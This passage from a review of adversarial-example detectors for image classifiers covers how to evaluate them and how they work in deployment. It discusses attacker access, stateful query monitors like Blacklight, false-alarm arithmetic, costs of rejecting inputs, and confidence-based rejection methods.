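Rojas's search took about 100 seconds per image to try all twelve balances on one graphics card, and he argues that a much longer search would be impractical. With 1,000 steps instead of 20, it would take about 83 minutes per image, or nearly six days for 100 images. That is too slow for every experiment during development, but reasonable for a final test of a worst-case claim. For such a test, a thorough search on a small sample is more informative than a weak search on thousands of images.

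A general claim of robustness also needs tests with several kinds of change. Joe and colleagues' detector had a success ratio of 40% against L∞ changes at the training budget and 72% against L1 changes. A designer can reasonably limit a claim to one distance and one budget, but the claim should state those limits. The evaluator also needs to check that every altered image stays within them, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend.

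Evaluators should also report success at a fixed false rejection rate, because the choice of measure can change which detector looks better. At the training budget on CIFAR-10, Joe and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 69%, averaged over classes, while the two adversarially trained classifiers had 89% and 91%. But at a 1% false rejection rate, their detector did as well as or slightly better than both classifiers.

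Finally, someone other than the designer should try to defeat the detector. Designers may stop too early when an attack fails, because that is the result they hope for. Outsiders have less reason to stop, though an outsider promoting a rival detector also has an interest in the outcome. No outside re-test of Joe and colleagues' detector or RADAR appears to have been published, so the evidence for both comes from their designers.

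Designers can make outside tests easier by releasing working code and trained weights. Rojas had to leave out some detectors because their code was not public or did not run in PyTorch, the software he used to calculate gradients through each detector.

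## Detectors in use: limited attacker access, false alarms and rejected inputs

Few real attackers know a detector's weights and threshold. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that assuming such knowledge has held back useful defences. A company that runs a classifier can log requests, limit their number, close accounts and change its rules after an attack. The usual research test excludes these measures because it gives the attacker unlimited access to an isolated model and lets the defender prepare only once.

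### How attackers get their information

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about hospital staff who hide improper access to patient records from a model that flags unusual requests. The attacker in that paper can inspect the model's internals and knows at least part of the access log. A week's log averaged 82,498 accesses, so even 30% of it is about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week, which is far fewer, though the comparison is rough because one patient can generate several accesses.

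Real incidents give a more mixed picture. Eykholt and colleagues describe four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, whose entries date from 2019 and 2020:

- Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, exposed source code and credentials through a misconfigured server. Anyone who found them could have downloaded details of its models and prepared an attack offline.
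- Proofpoint, an email security company, put its model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails. Researchers used them to train a substitute model and design emails that evaded the original.
- Researchers at Kaspersky trained a substitute for their own company's malware detector from its answers to queries, and made files that evaded the detector.
- Two fraudsters in China used a modified phone to feed synthetic faces directly into a facial recognition app, which apparently let them try as often as they liked.

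Only the Clearview leak could have given an attacker close to full knowledge, which supports the objection. But the leak also shows that secrecy can fail, and the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases show that attackers can succeed without access to the model. None of the four descriptions gives a detection rate or false rejection rate for a detector in use.

Eykholt and colleagues also cite a study of a working system that detects phishing web pages. The study found only a few adversarial inputs, and none came from a published attack method. The attackers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling. These changes can exceed a small perturbation budget, and all five detectors compared in *Provable Adversarial Detection* did poorly on blurred images. Testing a detector only against small, calculated changes may therefore miss what real attackers do.

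### Single inputs and sequences of queries

The detectors discussed so far mostly judge one input at a time. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) instead proposes detecting the search for an adversarial example. An attacker who sees only a system's labels usually has to send it many nearly identical images to find one.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's monitor stores recent queries from each account. A network converts each image into a short list of numbers that should change little when someone shifts or rotates the picture. The monitor raises an alarm if the average distance between a new query and the most similar earlier ones is too small, and the provider then closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if sent in random order. They measure the defence by how many accounts an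 attacker needs, since each new account may require a phone number or a credit card.

| How the attacker prepares the image | What a single-input detector can examine | What a query monitor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries to the real system | Each query and the final image | The pattern of similar queries |
| A substitute trained on the system's answers | The final image | The training queries, which may look ordinary |
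| A substitute trained on other data | The final image | No search queries |
| A leaked copy of the model | The final image | No search queries |

Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their query monitor cannot detect an attack prepared without queries, and suggest combining it with training that makes the classifier resist transferred examples. Attacks prepared on a substitute model have to transfer to the target, so they probably rely mainly on feature-based adversarial examples, which a second network is less likely to catch. The attacks that a query monitor misses therefore include some of the hardest for single-input detectors to catch.

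### Tests of simple query monitors

Eykholt and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Square attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. Without a monitor, all 100 trials of each attack succeeded. Against the ordinarily trained classifier, PGD needed about 7 queries on average and Square about 63. Adversarial training raised these figures to about 21 and 72.

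They then added three monitors that stored the last 50 queries. One raised an alarm if two queries were within 8/255 of each other in L∞ distance. The other two, a locality-sensitive hash and a published system called Blacklight, compared compact fingerprints of the images. To succeed, the attacker now had to get a wrong label before an alarm. The table shows how many of the 100 trials succeeded.

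| Monitor | PGD, ordinary training | PGD, adversarial training | Square, ordinary training | Square, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L∞ distance | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

The monitors stopped most attackers who were unaware of them. However, PGD often fooled the ordinary classifier in the first round of the attack, before the monitors had a second round to compare. Adversarial training made the attacker's search longer and gave the monitors more chances to detect it, so the two defences work well together.

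The PGD results are less relevant to real systems because an attacker who can calculate gradients normally has a copy of the model and can search on it without the provider seeing. The Square results better represent an attacker who has to query the provider.

Attackers who suspected a monitor succeeded more often. Against Blacklight and the adversarially trained classifier, their successes rose from 7 to as many as 25 with PGD and from 13 to 23 with Square, but the successful Square attacks took about 110 rounds on average instead of about 3. Eykholt and colleagues write that success approaches 100% with enough extra effort, although their table contains no result that high. They value the delay because it gives the provider time to respond.

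They concede that monitoring only slows an attacker who probes the system and does not stop one who trains a substitute model on the answers to ordinary queries. Other monitors try to detect that kind of copying. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of them can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model.

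### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 80% of the attacks and has a false rejection rate of 1%. It raises 80 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

80 ÷ (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%.

At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need 168 hours to find the 80 attacks, and the detector would miss the other 20. An alarm still raises the chance that an input is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 126.

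The next table varies the two rates for the same million inputs. Its first two rows use the detection rates that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured on CIFAR-10 against an informed attacker using PGD.

| False rejection rate | Attacks caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38.8% | 39 | 49,995 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 21.5% | 22 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
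| 0.1% | 80% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

A detector that catches 80% of adversarial inputs would have to reject only about 0.008% of clean inputs for half its alarms to be real. That is about one of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, too few to measure the rate reliably.

Repeated alarms from one account are stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. If each account sent 50 ordinary images, and false alarms were independent and occurred on 1% of them, only about 1 in 7,000 accounts would raise five or more alarms. An attacker who sent 50 altered images, each with an 80% chance of detection, would almost certainly raise at least five. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because someone with unusual images may send many of them.

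Query monitors can also raise false alarms when ordinary images look alike. Blacklight raised none when Eykholt and colleagues ran it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, but those collections contain mostly separate photographs and recordings. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) mixed ordinary images and attack queries with stills from surveillance cameras, where one frame looks much like the next. The stills caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but cut its average detection rate from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

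Lee and colleagues keep a sensitive similarity check and add a second check on how the classifier's confidence changes over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such drift in camera stills, and use the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to distinguish attacks from stills. In one experiment, the combined system flagged none of the harmless sequences. However, a camera that follows a slowly changing scene might still produce a drift. The second check also needs at least 15 similar queries to start.

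With both checks, Lee and colleagues report an average detection rate of 100% on both datasets, and false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The meaning of the 6% is unclear because the paper describes the rate both as the share of benign queries wrongly flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are benign. Each test sequence apparently had 7,000 benign images and 50 attack queries, so there would be about 3 false alarms per sequence if 6% of the flagged queries were benign, but 420 if 6% of the benign images were flagged.

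Hooda and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often a monitor can detect an attack query at a given false alarm rate. The limit falls as the designer allows fewer false alarms, but it is too loose to be very useful in practice. Their experiments are better evidence of this trade-off than the theorem. In tests on up to a million images, Blacklight and another monitor always raised more false alarms when set to detect more attack queries.

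### What to do with a rejected input

Whether to reject an input depends on how much harm a rejection does compared with a wrong label. For two classes, *ATRO* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a loss of c to a rejection, so the system should reject an input when the chance of a wrong label is greater than c. If c is ½ or more, there is no reason to reject, because choosing the likelier of two labels is wrong at most half the time. In the example with 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, 1 alarm in 126 is an attack. Ignoring the classifier's ordinary mistakes, rejection is worthwhile there only if it does less than 1/126 as much harm as accepting an attack.

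Human review is expensive, but it suits adversarial examples because a person can usually still recognise the altered image. However, an attacker can delay other people's cases by filling the review queue with inputs that the detector will reject, even if the classifier would label them correctly. A very small change to an image may be enough to get it rejected, as Chen and colleagues found for one published detector of altered digits.

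A slower, more robust model can handle rejected inputs instead of human reviewers. If it needs 100 times as much computation per input as the classifier and receives 1% of inputs, it doubles the total computation. An attacker who pushes the rejection rate to 10% raises the total to 11 times what the classifier uses alone. The adversarial example may also transfer to the slower model and cause the same mistake. Running a modest second model on every input takes less computation, and the amount is more predictable. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's classifier and detector together took between 0.36 and 1.4 milliseconds per image in their tests.

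Refusing to answer is the easiest response for the operator, but it may cause problems for someone else. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to adjust the speed. An attacker who wants to disrupt the car has succeeded, although the rejection is counted as a failed attack in the attack success ratio. A spam filter can't really refuse, because it still has to deliver the email or hold it back.

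A service can close accounts only if its users have them, and a false alarm may cut off a customer who sends camera stills. Lee and colleagues also list reporting the attack and investigating the queries as possible responses. They note that someone might flood a monitor with similar but harmless images.

Chen and colleagues include the cost of rejection in their measure of robustness. In one version, rejecting an image that someone has changed by r, within a budget of ε, costs

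(1 − r/ε)^t,

where t is zero or more and sets how quickly the cost falls. With t = 1, rejecting an unchanged image costs as much as a wrong label, rejecting one changed by half the budget costs half as much, and rejecting one changed by the full budget costs nothing. This encourages a system to label slightly altered images correctly. It doesn't suit a system whose attackers want rejections, because they can use the full budget. Such a system needs a cost for every rejection, whatever the size of the change.

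### Combining two measures of confidence

Designers can reduce unnecessary rejections by rejecting only inputs the classifier is likely to mislabel, whether or not someone has altered them. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recommend this for adversarially trained classifiers, which label many adversarial examples correctly.

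Their method starts from *confidence*, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chooses, and *true confidence*, the probability it gives to the correct label. If the classifier is 70% confident that a frog is a truck, it can give "frog" at most 30%. So among inputs with confidence above ½, true confidence is above ½ when the chosen label is right and below ½ when it is wrong. Rejecting inputs with true confidence below ½ would therefore remove every mistake in this group.

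A working system can't calculate true confidence because it doesn't know the correct label. Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate it. The network outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and the system calculates

rectified confidence = confidence × A.

The ideal A is true confidence divided by confidence, which equals 1 when the predicted label is right. Suppose A is always within ξ/2 of its ideal value, where 0 ≤ ξ < 1. Pang and colleagues prove that if the system first rejects every input with confidence of 1/(2 − ξ) or less, the remaining inputs will have rectified confidence above ½ when the predicted label is right and below ½ when it is wrong.

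For example, if A is within 0.2 of the ideal, then ξ = 0.4 and confidence must exceed 0.625. When the label is right, the ideal A is 1, so A is at least 0.8 and rectified confidence exceeds 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the classifier labels a frog "truck" with 70% confidence, "frog" has at most 30%, so the ideal A is at most 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 and the actual A is at most 0.63. Rectified confidence is then at most 0.7 × 0.63 ≈ 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the system rejects the image.

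The theorem does not guarantee that A is accurate. The system can't check A's accuracy without the correct label, and an attacker can search for images on which A is wrong. Pang and colleagues say only about half of the adversarial examples in one of their experiments met the theorem's conditions. They also had difficulty controlling how many correct answers the combined rule rejects, so their main tests use rectified confidence alone.

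In those tests, the threshold let the system reject at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs. On CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD at 8/255, an adversarially trained classifier was right on 58.2% of the inputs it accepted, compared with 57.3% when it used ordinary confidence to decide what to reject. In a similar test with true confidence, accuracy was 88.8%. A good estimate of true confidence would therefore improve accuracy a great deal, but the trained network achieved little of that improvement.

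Pang and colleagues also measured the smallest L∞ change that both fooled the classifier and gave a rectified confidence above the median for the training images. It was about 2.6 times as large as the change needed to fool only the classifier. A practical threshold would be easier to pass than the median because it has to accept most ordinary images.

Making a classifier more robust can make it worse at deciding which inputs to reject. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many forms of adversarial training and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty scores worse at separating the remaining mistakes from correct answers. As a result, some confident mistakes passed the rejection test.

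Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence. For each class c, the network produces a non-negative number e_c, and the probability of the class is

(e_c + 1) ÷ (sum of e + number of classes).

If the system finds no evidence for any of ten classes, it gives each a probability of 10% and would normally reject the image. Training penalises both mistakes on unchanged images and changes in the evidence when an attack alters the image. Sournac and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and useful uncertainty scores than earlier methods achieved. Their main comparison uses AutoAttack, which does not target the rejection rule.
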